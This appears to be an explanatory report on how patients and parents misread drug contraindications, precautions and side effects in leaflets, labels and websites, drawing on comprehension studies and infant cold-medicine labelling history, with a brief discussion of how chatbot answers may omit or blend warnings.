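# How patients and caregivers misread drug contraindications, and what this means for medication answers from AI

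## What a contraindication is and how patients come to read one

A contraindication is a circumstance in which a person should not take a medicine because the risk outweighs any likely benefit. It can be an illness, an allergy, pregnancy, the person's age or another medicine they already take. Companies and regulators write contraindications mainly for doctors and pharmacists, but patients and caregivers sometimes have to apply them without professional help, such as when someone buys a painkiller off a shelf, a parent gives a child syrup at night or a daughter sorts her father's tablets. They rely on a leaflet, a label, a web page or, increasingly, an answer from an AI system.

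Some readers miss a warning that applies to them, or notice it and discount it. Others overestimate a small risk and go without a medicine that would have helped. Researchers have seldom tested whether patients understand the word "contraindicated". They have mostly tested plainer wording such as "do not use" and "ask a doctor before use", or lists of side effects, and each requires a different response from the reader.

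### Contraindication, precaution, side effect

Ibuprofen is a non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID), one of a family of common painkillers. *Package leaflets for medicinal products for human use* (2024), from the Swedish medicines regulator, Läkemedelsverket, provides model sentences for these drugs. The contraindication in the NSAID text rules out the medicine for anyone who has or has had a stomach ulcer, or who is sensitive to acetylsalicylic acid (aspirin). The next sentence advises people with asthma to consult a doctor before using the medicine. This is a precaution, a weaker warning that means the person may be able to use the medicine, but only with advice, monitoring or a changed dose. Indigestion after a tablet is a side effect, an unwanted effect that the medicine may cause.

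Contraindications and precautions depend on facts about the patient and affect the decision to start a medicine. A side effect is something the medicine may cause afterwards. Readers can easily confuse a contraindication with a side effect when the same condition appears as both. The ibuprofen leaflet, for example, lists ulcers both as a reason not to take the medicine and as a possible result of taking it. A reader who has had an ulcer and mistakes the first mention for the second will think about how unlikely an ulcer is, and overlook that their medical history is a reason not to take ibuprofen.

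In the United States, prescribing information, the approved technical text on a medicine for health professionals, has separate headings for contraindications, warnings and precautions, and adverse reactions (side effects). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the rules for this text in section 201.57 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. FDA (2017) reserves the contraindications section for situations in which the risk of use "clearly outweighs any possible therapeutic benefit". Companies must list "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities", so they cannot include allergy to the drug unless a severe allergy has been demonstrated. If no contraindications are known, the section must contain only the word "None". The warnings and precautions section covers serious adverse reactions and other hazards, the limits they put on use, and the steps to take if they occur. It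 has a lower threshold for inclusion, requiring only reasonable evidence of a causal link.

The European counterpart of this text is the Summary of Product Characteristics. The European Commission's *A Guideline on Summary of Product Characteristics (SmPC)* (2009) uses section 4.3 for situations where the medicine "must not be given for safety reasons", and section 4.4 for conditions in which use could be acceptable if the prescriber meets special requirements, such as regular liver tests. Europe has broader criteria for contraindications than the United States. Section 4.3 always includes allergy to the active substance or any other ingredient, and a strong theoretical reason is enough to prohibit a combination of medicines.

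So the same fact about a patient can be a contraindication in one document and only a caution in another. On the standard US label for nonprescription ibuprofen, a past ulcer is a reason to ask a doctor before use, while in the Swedish model text it is a reason not to take the drug at all. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is contraindicated after an ulcer could get two different answers, each consistent with an official document.

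### From the professional text to a chatbot's answer

The ulcer warning that reaches a patient in a European country begins in section 4.3, where ibuprofen texts typically name an active ulcer or a history of repeated ulcers or bleeding. The company drafts this text and the regulator assesses it. According to the European Commission, the company cannot change the content after approval without the regulator's agreement. The intended readers are professionals, but even they struggle with such documents. In the preamble to its *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006), the FDA conceded that US prescribing information had grown so long and complex that practitioners had trouble finding the most critical points.

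The package leaflet is the approved patient text that European and British law requires with a medicine. The company also writes this text, which must agree with the professional version. The heading "Contraindications" becomes "Do not take X if", followed by a list, and the precautions move to a passage that advises the reader to talk to a doctor or pharmacist first. Sweden's medicines agency, Läkemedelsverket, expects the leaflet to include every contraindication and explain why each one matters. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 27 studies, describes the usual steps as a medical and regulatory review, a rewrite for patients, a check of the safety-critical wording, and then a test on intended users. European law requires companies to consult target patient groups, but studies have still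 found that readers understand the contraindications in leaflets poorly.

In the United States, the written information patients get depends on the medicine. Medicines sold without a prescription carry a standard Drug Facts label. Some prescription medicines come with an FDA-approved Medication Guide. For others, the pharmacy may provide its own information sheet, and these vary in quality. In 2023 the FDA proposed replacing Medication Guides with a single one-page sheet called Patient Medication Information.

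The pharmacy label shortens the warning further. For a prescribed medicine, the pharmacy prints a label with the patient's name, the dose and perhaps a short stock warning, and a pharmacist checks it against the prescription. No regulator approves the label on an individual bottle. A typical ibuprofen label includes advice to take the tablets with food but no mention of ulcers, on the assumption that the prescriber has already asked about them and that the patient has the leaflet.

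Patients may also read about a contraindication in a chatbot's answer. A chatbot is a language model offered as a conversation. A language model is an AI system that learns to produce text by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well how a passage continues. When someone asks a chatbot about ibuprofen, it composes a new answer piece by piece from what it learned in training, and the answer may blend Swedish, British and American wording, or an old leaflet and a new one. With retrieval, software first searches for a document, such as the current leaflet, and adds passages from it to the model's input, so that the model can answer from those passages and not only from what it learned in training. The answer then depends on whether the search found the right part of the right document and whether the model used it.

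Nobody writes the chatbot's version in advance, and the next person to ask may get different wording. The company behind the chatbot can test the model on sample questions, but no pharmacist or regulator ordinarily reads a particular answer before the patient does. An answer can also be accurate about dose and pain relief but leave out the ulcer warning. A harmful omission like this is hard for a reader to spot because nothing in the answer is false.

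*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by the US health policy research organisation KFF, found that 32% of adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year, about the same share as had used social media. That figure covers all kinds of health questions, so the share who asked about medicines can't be larger. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), which describes a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, reports that people use chatbots to look up treatments, among other things. Nearly all the users in that survey found the information helpful, but this is weak evidence of safety because an answer that leaves something out can seem just as helpful as a complete one.

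### Vagueness before any patient reads the text

Some of the difficulty starts in the professional text. In *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics*, Andrikyan and colleagues (2022) studied 158 medicines sold in all three countries, a mix of the most prescribed and the most recently approved. They read the professional text for each medicine in each country, 474 texts in all. They kept only absolute prohibitions, leaving out softer phrases such as "should not", and split compound entries, so that "recent brain or spinal injury" became two terms. This gave them 3,999 terms to rate.

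They counted a term as clear if one could safely assume that nearly all prescribers would agree on whether it applied to a given patient. By that standard, 1,072 terms (26.8%) were unclear.

| Findings of Then and colleagues | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute contraindications per medicine, on average | 11.7 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Texts with no absolute contraindication (of 158) | 0 | 4 | 16 |
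| Terms rated unclear | 27.2% | 28.5% | 22.6% |
| Terms that the researchers could not translate into computer codes | 60.9% | 63.6% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the first row by the third gives about three vague contraindications per medicine in German texts and about one in American texts. The stricter American rule on what can be listed partly explains why American lists are shorter, but it cannot explain why German and British lists differ, since both follow the same European guideline.

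The share of unclear terms also varies widely by subject. Immune system terms, which include allergies, make up more than a quarter of the total, and only 4.9% of them were unclear. Without them, the unclear share rises to about 35%. Liver terms were unclear most often, at 184 of 243 (75.7%). Professional texts use many phrases for liver problems, including "hepatic diseases", "hepatic dysfunction" and "severe hepatic impairment", often without a test result or grade to define them. Weisbach, Schuster and colleagues (2022) note in *Inconsistencies and Ambiguities in Liver-Disease-Related Contraindications* that it remains uncertain which of these terms is best suited to guide treatment.

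Other contraindications are easy to recognise as vague. The German text for methotrexate, a drug that dampens the immune system, prohibits use with "increased alcohol consumption" but gives no amount. The US text for carvedilol, a heart medicine, lists "severe bradycardia", a very slow heartbeat, without giving a heart rate. German and British texts for the blood thinner apixaban rule it out in a clinical situation "if considered a significant risk factor for major bleeding", which leaves the judgement to the doctor.

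A second analyst independently rated 400 of the terms and agreed on clarity for 96.8% of them, so the researchers applied their rule consistently. But they were judging how prescribers would read a term, and did not observe prescribers disagreeing over real patients. Some of the loose wording is also deliberate. Then and colleagues accept that no text can foresee every case, though they also suspect that companies may choose broad wording to shift legal responsibility onto the prescriber.

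When a contraindication says only "liver disease," a doctor can use training and a blood test to judge whether it applies, but a patient whose old scan showed a mildly fatty liver cannot tell. The leaflet writer can't clarify the term because the leaflet has to follow the professional text, and a chatbot that retrieves the official wording gets the same vague term.

Software has a related problem with contraindications, but a contraindication that is hard to code is not necessarily vague. Schechner, Andrikyan and colleagues (2026), in *Development and analysis of a SmPC-based machine-readable dataset of contraindications*, extracted 4,676 contraindications from the texts of the 688 most prescribed drugs in Germany and could turn only 45.5% of them into rules that a computer can check against a patient record. The most common obstacle, in 820 of the 2,547 failures, was allergy to the drug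 itself, which is clear to a human reader.

In the same dataset, about 87% of the contraindications pair a drug with a clinical condition, and only about 11% pair it with another drug or group of drugs. Checking a list of current medicines, the focus of much prescribing software, therefore misses most contraindications. Memorising the common ones would not help much either, since the ten most frequent situations cover just 19% of the entries that the researchers could code.

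### Five steps from warning to action

Even when the wording of a contraindication is clear, the reader still has five things to do. This report uses them to order the cases because people fail at different points, and a remedy for one failure may not help with another. The division is the report's own and does not come from a regulator or study.

1. Find the warning. The ulcer line has to be in whatever the reader consults, and the reader has to get to it. Someone who relies on a pharmacy label or a chatbot answer without that line stops here, however carefully they read.
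2. Understand it. The reader has to know what an ulcer is, and to see that "have had" includes one that healed.
3. Recognise that it applies. A man whose ulcer healed twenty years ago may not think of himself as someone with a stomach problem. A caregiver has a harder job, because the relevant fact lies in another person's history and the caregiver may never have heard of it.
4. Give it the right weight. Treating the ulcer warning as routine small print is one error. A person with asthma who takes "consult a doctor" for a ban makes the opposite one, and may go without pain relief for no reason.
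5. Act. That may mean leaving the tablets in the box, asking a pharmacist or choosing a different painkiller. People can get everything else right and still take the ibuprofen because it is two in the morning and there is nothing else in the house.

Losses add up across the steps. If nine in ten readers managed each step, and failures were independent, only 59 in 100 would get through all five. Real failures are probably not independent, since a person who struggles to read the leaflet may struggle at several points, but the calculation still shows why a good score on one step shouldn't be treated as a measure of safety. A good average across many messages can also mislead. Yang and colleagues found that readers in label tests sometimes failed on contraindications even when overall results were strong. Most of the experiments in their review measured whether people could find information,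 understand it or estimate a risk straight after reading. None of the 27 studies directly demonstrated a fall in medication errors.

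## How adults read contraindications and precautions in leaflets and on drug websites

Patients understand most of a package leaflet, but contraindications are one of the exceptions. The most direct evidence is a 2005 study by Swedish researchers. According to a 2016 review for the European Commission, they randomly picked 30 of the 165 medicines that doctors in Sweden had prescribed at least 100,000 times in 1999. Experts assessed the layout, language and content of each leaflet. Patients who collected the medicines from 24 randomly chosen pharmacies then answered a questionnaire about how well they recognised and understood the information in the same leaflets.

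The patients did well on most items but badly on contraindications and the risk of interactions with other medicines. Nine of the 30 leaflets gave no information about interactions, which may explain some of the trouble with that item. The review mentions no such gap for contraindications, so the wording is more likely the cause there.

The researchers also compared the leaflets that scored low on these two warnings with those that scored high. The low-scoring leaflets had more complex messages and older readers. Because this was a comparison of leaflets, it cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of the text. A leaflet for a heart medicine, for example, probably has both a longer list of prohibitions and older readers than one for a course of penicillin. Later summaries, including the one by Yang and colleagues, still more or less conclude that older people understand contraindications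 less well. Someone who took age to be the whole problem might enlarge the print without simplifying the text.

Contraindications are also harder to apply than most sentences in a leaflet, because readers have to recognise whether each one applies to them. "Store below 25°C" applies to everyone who has the medicine, while "Do not take this if you have severe heart failure" applies to very few. Medina-Córdoba, Cadavid and colleagues (2021), in *Factors that Facilitate and Hinder the Comprehension of Patient Information Leaflets (PILs)*, reviewed 51 studies and found that negative phrasing makes a leaflet harder to understand, which is a problem for any warning that begins "do not take". They also found that people who take more kinds of medicine understand leaflets less well, and these people have the most interactions to check.

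Readers in several of those 51 studies thought they had understood more than they had, and some could not explain what they had just read in their own words. American data also suggest that readers overestimate their understanding. Yang and colleagues cite a national survey of 3,852 adults who remembered receiving a Medication Guide, 87% of whom rated it between "about average" and "very easy" to understand. When other researchers tested 449 patients on such guides, the average score was 52.7%. These were different people, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other, but pharmacists should probably not rely on patients saying that they understand.

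The leaflets in the Swedish study date from before October 2005, when the European requirement to consult patients took effect. The review for the European Commission cites a German comparison that found some improvement in leaflets for medicines marketed since then, though patients would hardly have noticed it because only new products needed testing. Complaints have continued, with 55% of respondents (1,124 people) reporting problems with the readability of leaflets in a survey cited by The Pharmaceutical Journal. Nobody seems to have repeated the Swedish study on current leaflets, so its low score for contraindications is a reason for concern about today's leaflets but does not measure them.

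### Precautions that readers take for side effects

A low score does not show what readers thought the warning meant. In *Consumer confusion between prescription drug precautions and side effects*, Amoozegar, Rupert and colleagues (2017), a team that included FDA researchers, examined whether people confuse the two. They showed 873 people a website for one of four fictitious drugs, each with both precautions and side effects. Participants then wrote down what they remembered, and the researchers noted whether they mentioned a precaution and, if so, how they had interpreted it.

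About 15% of participants, roughly 130 people, mentioned at least one precaution. The 59.7% who misinterpreted precautions as possible side effects must be a share of this group, not of the full sample, because the researchers could judge an interpretation only when someone had mentioned a precaution. So about 78 people, 9% of the full sample, demonstrably mistook a precaution for a side effect. With a group of 130, the margin of error on the 59.7% is about eight percentage points either way.

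The other 91% did not necessarily read the precautions correctly, since most of them (around 740 people) mentioned none. Some may not have noticed any, while others may have noticed them but thought the side effects were more worth writing down. The question was open-ended, so their answers don't show which.

Participants who misread the precautions also rated the drugs as significantly more likely to cause side effects. Age, education and literacy did not appear to predict who made the mistake. This suggests that good readers make it too, although a modest difference might not show up in a group of 130.

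The mistake matters because the two kinds of warning call for different responses, as with the two mentions of ulcers in the ibuprofen leaflet. If a leaflet warns that "people with kidney disease should not take this", those people need to ask for another medicine before the first dose, and the warning doesn't apply to readers with healthy kidneys. "This may cause kidney disease" concerns everyone who takes the medicine. They need to weigh the chance of harm against the benefit and, if they decide to take it, watch for symptoms and have any blood tests.

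Someone who reads the kidney contraindication as a side effect could make either of two mistakes. A woman with kidney disease may take the tablets because she thinks they can't give her a disease she already has. A man with healthy kidneys may refuse a suitable medicine because he fears it will damage them. A caregiver could make the same mistakes on behalf of either. Amoozegar and colleagues tested precautions, so their figures don't show how often readers misread an outright "do not take".

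Official texts can make it easier to mistake a contraindication for a side effect. The Swedish Medical Products Agency (Läkemedelsverket) asks companies to give the reason for a contraindication, and its example is "May increase the risk of heart failure". Without the heading, readers can't tell that sentence from a description of a side effect. A relative reading it out over the phone, or software that retrieves single passages, could easily leave the heading out.

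Lay people confuse other categories too. In *General Public Views, Attitudes, and Experiences toward Drug Safety in Dubai*, an interview study, every participant gave drug interactions as an example of side effects. In *Exploring consumer opinions on the presentation of side‐effects information*, Tong, Raynor and colleagues (2014) ran three focus groups in Sydney with 18 people aged 50 to 65, who had difficulty telling side effects from symptoms and allergies. One participant called yellowing of the skin an allergy. Someone who makes that mistake may later tell a doctor about an allergy they do not have, and could lose access to a useful drug because allergy to a medicine is a contraindication.

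Researchers have also sometimes grouped contraindications with side effects. *Testimonials and Informational Videos on Branded Prescription Drug Websites* used a single "risk recall" score for a blood pressure drug, giving participants one point for recalling that it could not be taken in pregnancy and one point each for recalling diarrhoea, rash and cough. A participant who recalled only the rash would score the same as one who recalled only the pregnancy warning.

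Mantzari, Vogt and Marteau (2014), in *Does incentivising pill-taking ‘crowd out’ risk-information processing?*, came closer to a direct test. They told 275 staff, students and alumni of London universities about a fictitious memory pill and listed six situations, such as pregnancy, high blood pressure and liver problems. Participants had to decide whether people in each situation should avoid the pill altogether or take it with caution, which is the difference between a contraindication and a precaution. But the study was designed to test whether payment makes people neglect risks, and the published results include only a combined knowledge score that mixes these answers with memory for side effects. The parts of that score agreed poorly with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of internal consistency on which 1 is perfect) of 0.44. One would expect this if people who remember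 side effects well are not always the people who can sort contraindications from precautions, though short tests often give low values anyway.

### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

Some misunderstandings start with single words. For *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) recruited 215 adults without medical training at the Minnesota State Fair and tested them on 13 phrases a doctor might say or write. Participants answered some questions by multiple choice and others by explaining the phrase in their own words.

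| Phrase | What the doctor means | Share who understood |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening results are "negative" | The test found no cancer | 96% |
| "Your tumor is progressing" | The cancer is getting worse | 79% |
| "Nothing by mouth" | Do not eat or drink | 75% |
| "Your nodes are positive" | The cancer has spread | 67% |
| "Neuro exam is grossly intact" | The nerves seem broadly normal | 41% |
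| X-ray findings are "quite impressive" | Usually bad news | 21% |
| "NPO" | Do not eat or drink | 11% |
| "Have you been febrile?" | Have you had a fever? | 9% |
| "Occult infection" | A hidden infection | 2% |

People who have never met the word "febrile" may notice that they don't know it and ask. They have no such warning with "impressive", because they know the word but not how doctors use it. The choices for that question were good news, bad news or unsure. Someone guessing between good and bad would be right about half the time, so the fact that only 21% answered correctly suggests that the ordinary meaning led people to the wrong answer. More people thought an occult infection had something to do with a curse than knew it was a hidden one.

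About 65% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 35% of the US population, but education made a significant difference on only two of the phrases. More confident respondents were generally more likely to be right. Whether respondents read or heard the phrases made little difference.

Readers can misunderstand familiar words in leaflets without realizing it. In the Sydney focus groups, Tong and colleagues found that some people took the "likelihood" of a side effect to mean how soon it would start. One group agreed that a dry cough would start within 12 hours and yellow skin within 48. Others confused likelihood with severity. One participant could not see why a side effect should count as very serious if 97% of people would never get it. *Divided by a lack of common language?*, which examined the language of back pain treatment, similarly concluded that people may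 not understand a term even when it is familiar to them.

No study appears to have tested whether patients understand the word "contraindicated". It was not among the 13 phrases at the fair, and the Swedish questionnaire covered the contraindications in leaflets rather than the word itself. The word may be like "febrile", an obviously technical term that people either know or don't, but this is only a guess. European leaflets mostly avoid it, but patients could still see it in prescribing information or in a chatbot's answer that repeats the professional text.

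Plain words help a great deal. Understanding rose from 11% for "NPO" to 75% for "nothing by mouth", and tests of reworded warning stickers have also found gains. Even so, a quarter of the fairgoers misunderstood "nothing by mouth", an instruction about as simple as "do not take".

### Do readers underestimate risk?

UCLA Health's *Older people often incorrectly assume medicines don’t have potential side effects* describes a study of 81 people aged 50 and over. When a doctor had discussed side effects with them, participants still wrongly assumed there were none for 22% of the medicines (Medical Xpress, 2021). More than half had high health literacy and some college education, and while answering, participants could consult any written information they had received. Patients without those advantages might well do worse.

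One reason may be that people skip the warnings without realising it. *What side effects?* (Silverman, 2016) describes an experiment in which 29 people looked at a website for a fictitious allergy drug while a device tracked their eyes. About 80% said they had read at least half of the risk information, but the tracker showed that they had read little or none of it. The site mentioned 12 risks, and The Medicine Maker adds that nearly half the participants remembered none of them and nobody remembered more than four. Mariea Hoy, who led the study, pointed to people's feeling that they already knew about allergy drugs. The percentages are rough because the study covered only 29 people and one type of medicine, but the gap between what people said they had read and where they looked is hard to dismiss.

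Researchers get the opposite result when they show people a particular risk and ask how likely it is. European leaflets have long used fixed terms for the frequency of side effects. "Common" means 1% to 10% of users, and "rare" means 0.01% to 0.1%. In one randomised study, 120 people taking a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) after heart surgery or a heart attack read a statement about one side effect, either constipation or pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas). For each side effect, half the participants saw the frequency as a word and half as a number.

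| Side effect | Frequency in the statement | Average estimate after reading the word | Average estimate after reading the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation | "common" or 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis | "rare" or 0.04% | 18.0% | 2.1% |

Patients who read "common" overestimated the risk about fourteenfold, and those who read "rare" about 450-fold. Patients given the correct figure came much closer, but they still overestimated the risk of constipation about threefold and that of pancreatitis about fiftyfold. Each average came from only around 30 people, so a few very high guesses could have raised it. Patients who read words instead of numbers also had a lower opinion of the medicine.

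Later studies have mostly found the same. Yang and colleagues describe four experiments with more than 750 people in total, and two online trials, in which verbal terms raised people's estimates of side-effect risk. In a survey of 1,003 adults in England, 81.2% took "common" to mean more than 1 in 10, which is above the official range. People still ranked the terms in the right order: 45.0% thought a "common" side effect was likely to happen to them, and only 5.8% thought so of a "rare" one. Printing the number next to the word does not solve the problem. In a trial with 339 people, estimates for every side effect of the cancer drug paclitaxel were higher when a word accompanied the number than when the number appeared alone, though only four of the differences were statistically significant.

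Yang and colleagues have moderate confidence in this evidence, mainly because guessing on a questionnaire differs from deciding about a real medicine. *How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence peoples’ side‐effect expectations?*, which reports on the English survey, acknowledges that many of the survey's questions were about an imaginary drug. The statin patients, however, were judging a medicine they took every day.

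Overestimating the risk of side effects can also do harm. Medina-Córdoba and colleagues link it to less willingness to take medicines, and expecting a side effect may make people more likely to report one. In a placebo trial that Yang and colleagues describe, 54.5% of those who read the standard negative wording blamed the dummy tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a more positive version.

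Lay readers underestimate risk in some cases and overestimate it in others. The UCLA study asked whether people knew that a medicine had side effects at all, and the eye-tracking study measured whether they had read about them. The statin study measured how large people thought a risk was just after reading about it. Someone who never gets as far as the word "pancreatitis" won't consider the risk, but the same person might put the chance at one in five after reading that it is "rare".

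None of these studies asked about contraindications, where the reader only needs to recognise that the warning applies, not estimate the odds of harm.

### How one reader can make both mistakes

People read the side effects section of a leaflet more often than any other, according to Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2009) in *Communicating the Risk of Side Effects to Patients*. Side effects and interactions were also among the main topics in the focus groups for *Patient information leaflets: informing or frightening?*, where fear was the emotion that participants mentioned most. In *Impact of patient information leaflets on pain medication intake behavior*, a small pilot study, people who had just read a leaflet for the painkiller diclofenac recalled about eight of its 23 side effects and fewer than two of its eight benefits.

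The mistake that Amoozegar and colleagues found, taking a precaution for a side effect, can produce both errors at once. The reader counts an extra side effect, which makes the medicine look more dangerous in general, and misses a reason why it might be wrong for them in particular.

Suppose a man with severe kidney disease has an anti-inflammatory painkiller at home. He reads in the leaflet that indigestion is a "common" side effect and takes this to mean he has about a one in three chance of getting it. He then sees severe kidney disease listed under "Do not take" and mistakes it for another possible side effect. Because he is cautious and worried about his stomach, he takes half the dose with food instead of avoiding the drug.

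## Parents reading the labels of infant cold medicines

A baby can't mention an old allergy or describe how the last dose felt, so a parent reading a warning has to rely on what they know about the child and think to check. Research on infant cough and cold medicines has found that parents often make mistakes with age limits, even though age should be the easiest fact to check.

*Parental misinterpretations of over-the-counter pediatric cough and cold medication labels* (Lokker, Sanders, Perrin and colleagues, 2009) studied 182 caregivers of children aged one or younger, recruited from clinics at three US institutions. Most (87%) were the infants' mothers, and they averaged 12.5 years of education, slightly more than high school. The researchers tested the caregivers' literacy and numeracy, then asked them about four over-the-counter "infant" cough and cold medicines. Each label advised parents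 to consult a doctor before giving the product to a child under two.

Judging by the front of the package, the caregivers thought the product was suitable for children under two 86% of the time. When asked to look at the whole package, they said 51% of the time that they would give the medicine to a 13-month-old with a cold (O'Reilly, 2009, *Half of parents misinterpret OTC cough and cold medication labels*).

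The 51% seems to be a share of answers, not of people. Fox News' *Parents confused by labels on cold medications* reports that nearly three quarters of the parents would have given the baby at least one of the four products. If parents had accepted each product independently with a 51% chance, about 94% would have accepted at least one. So each parent's answers were fairly consistent across products. About a quarter of parents turned down all four, and the rest accepted nearly three on average.

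The fall from 86% to 51% suggests that reading the rest of the package helped. It is only a rough measure of how much, because the first question was about children under two in general and the second was about one baby with a cold.

### Why good readers got it wrong

The caregivers often relied on the word "infant", pictures of babies and teddy bears, and the dropper that came with the medicine. Some also relied on the phrase "pediatrician recommended". These clues reasonably suggested that the medicine was suitable for babies. But the advice to see a doctor was in the dosing directions, and Lokker and colleagues found that these influenced the caregivers only 47% of the time.

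Almost all the caregivers (99%) had adequate literacy, so they could presumably have read the line about doctors. But a literacy test measures whether people can read a passage they are given, and many of these parents already had an answer from the front of the box. The researchers also thought the Drug Facts label was complex enough to be hard to navigate.

Caregivers' numeracy was much lower than their literacy, with only 17% above a US ninth-grade level (about age 14). Those with weaker numeracy were more likely to give inappropriate reasons for using a medicine. This may be because dosing directions often come as a chart of ages and amounts, and the parent of a 13-month-old has to work out where months fit in a column of years. Only about two of the 182 caregivers lacked adequate literacy, too few to show how poor readers would have done.

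In Drug Store News' *Study* (2009), Heinz Schneider of the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, an industry trade group, objected that having caregivers judge a medicine by the front of the package alone was an "artificial scenario." That is a fair criticism of the 86% figure, but not of the 51% figure, because by then the caregivers could look at the whole package.

A more serious limit is the wording of the warning. "Consult a doctor" is a precaution rather than a contraindication, so a mother who planned to phone the paediatrician first could truthfully answer that she would give the medicine. The published percentages don't separate her from mothers who would have given it without calling. The study therefore tested whether parents defer to a doctor, and its results don't show how many would have ignored a "do not use" warning.

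The study is also better at detecting misunderstanding than disregard. A parent who concludes from a teddy bear on the label that a product suits all babies has misunderstood it. But a parent who would give the product to a 13-month-old could, for example, have missed the line about doctors, or read it and thought it overcautious. O'Reilly notes that more than 80% of the caregivers already used cough and cold medicines for their infants, and someone who has given a syrup several times without trouble may trust that experience more than the label.

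### From "consult a doctor" to "do not use"

The four products were no longer on sale when the results came out. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Understanding of cold medicine labels lacking* (2009), the manufacturers withdrew them after the researchers finished the study in 2007.

*The Use and Safety of Cough and Cold Medications* (Summerlin and Eiland, 2025) traces the case against infant cold medicines to 1976, when an FDA advisory panel recommended against marketing them for children under two. The doses for older children were simply fractions of the adult dose, a quarter for ages two to five and half for ages six to eleven. An FDA review later counted 54 deaths from decongestants and 69 from antihistamines among children under six between 1969 and 2006. Trials had not shown that the medicines worked in young children.

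Manufacturers withdrew infant cold medicines in October 2007, and in January 2008 the FDA advised against giving any cold medicine to a child under two. In October 2008 manufacturers agreed to label the remaining products "Do not use in children under 4 years of age." According to FDA's *Should You Give Kids Medicine for Coughs and Colds?*, that wording is still in use. The label flatly prohibits use under four, but manufacturers adopted it voluntarily, and the FDA's own advice still stops at age two. The American Academy of Pediatrics urges caution until a child is over six. The parent of a three-year-old could therefore find two official-looking age limits that rule the medicine out and one that doesn't.

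Emergency visits fell after these changes. In *Cough and Cold Medication Adverse Events After Market Withdrawal and Labeling Revision*, Hampton, Nguyen and colleagues (2013) used records from 63 US hospitals for 2004 to 2011 to estimate how many visits for harm from medicines involved cough and cold products. They separated doses caregivers gave from doses children found and swallowed on their own.

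| Age of child | What changed | Share before, doses given by caregivers | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | Withdrawal of infant products, 2007 | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 2 to 3 | "Do not use" labels, announced 2008 | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The share of visits fell by about the same proportion in both groups (55% and 54%), although the products had been withdrawn from sale for the first group and only relabeled for the second. The second estimate is rough, with a confidence interval for the fall of 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points. The overall share of visits did not change significantly among children aged four to eleven, whom the new wording did not cover, so a general decline in the use of these medicines is unlikely to explain the falls.

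The drop in visits can't be attributed to the label alone, because news coverage and education campaigns came at the same time. The label's effect was also delayed. *Cold and Cough Medicines*, a page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention archived in January 2009, warned that packages with the old labels would stay on sale until new stock replaced them. Of the remaining visits by two- and three-year-olds, 88.8% followed a child getting into the medicine unsupervised, which better wording could do little to prevent.

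Australia had a similar fall. It required new labels on non-herbal cough and cold medicines in 2012, and changed the labels of those with sedating antihistamines again in 2020. For *Over‐the‐counter cough and cold medicines* (2023), Arbaeen, Wheate and colleagues counted calls about these medicines involving children under six to the New South Wales poisons centre, which takes about half of the country's poisoning calls. The annual average fell from 1,067 before the 2012 change to 587 after it. The researchers found no significant decline in calls about products with sedating antihistamines but no decongestant after the 2020 change, though they had less than two years of data.

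Just over half of the Australian calls concerned accidental exposures, and 47.5% concerned errors in treatment, such as a wrong dose. Only the errors have much to do with reading a label. The study had no comparison group, and education campaigns may have contributed to the fall. Calls about herbal products, which were exempt from the 2012 rules, rose by about 25% a year. Companies launched many of these products after 2012 and could still label them as suitable for young children. The products are generally safe, though there is little evidence that they work. Some parents may have followed the new warning on cold medicines and bought herbal products that didn't carry it.

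### Parents who still gave the medicine

Many parents kept giving the medicines to children under four. In January 2013, more than four years after manufacturers announced the new wording, the C.S. Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan polled 498 parents of children aged three or younger. Four in ten had given cough medicine or a multi-symptom cold medicine the last time their child had a cold, and one in four had given a decongestant. The margin of error was 8 to 11 percentage points. The fall in emergency visits is consistent with this, since most doses do no visible harm.

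The pollsters seem undecided about why parents give young children cough and cold medicines despite the label warnings. The headline of Mott Poll's *Parents ignore warning labels, give cough & cold meds to young kids* (2013) implies that parents saw the warning and disregarded it, but the text suggests that many "may be unaware" of it. The published results cover only what parents gave, so they don't favor either explanation. Use did not differ by household income, but this is weak evidence against poor reading as the cause because income is a crude measure of literacy.

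A third possibility is that someone the parents trusted had told them to use the medicine. Arbaeen and colleagues studied calls to a poisons centre during the 2018 cold season. Of the 250 calls with enough information to assess, 92 involved use outside the label's terms. The centre recorded in 53 cases whether a health professional had recommended that use, and in 39 of those (74%) a professional had. Those parents had not misunderstood or ignored the warning. Families who call a poisons centre are unusual, so the 74% may not hold for others, but professionals' knowledge does appear patchy. Bača, Fürstová and colleagues report the same problem among Czech paediatricians in *Low awareness of proper use of cold and cough medication* (2026).

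### A warning on the front of the box

If parents decide from the front of the package, one remedy is to print the warning there. Lokker and colleagues doubted that a single warning statement would be enough. Matthew Grissinger of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, who was not involved in their study, called relabelling on its own a "low-leverage strategy", because it depends on parents reading the label, understanding it and asking questions. He wanted shops to move the medicines close to the pharmacy counter.

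Shonna Yin of New York University tested the idea in a randomised trial, registered as NCT03126851, which grew out of a project in the FDA's Safe Use Initiative. Syfrah, a website that republishes trial registrations, lists 312 participants and an end date of August 2018. Parents of children under six saw boxes with one of four front panels:

- no age information
- an age range
- an age range and an explicit written warning
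- an age range, the written warning and a pictogram

The main outcome was whether parents decided correctly, from the age information, if the medicine was suitable for their own child.

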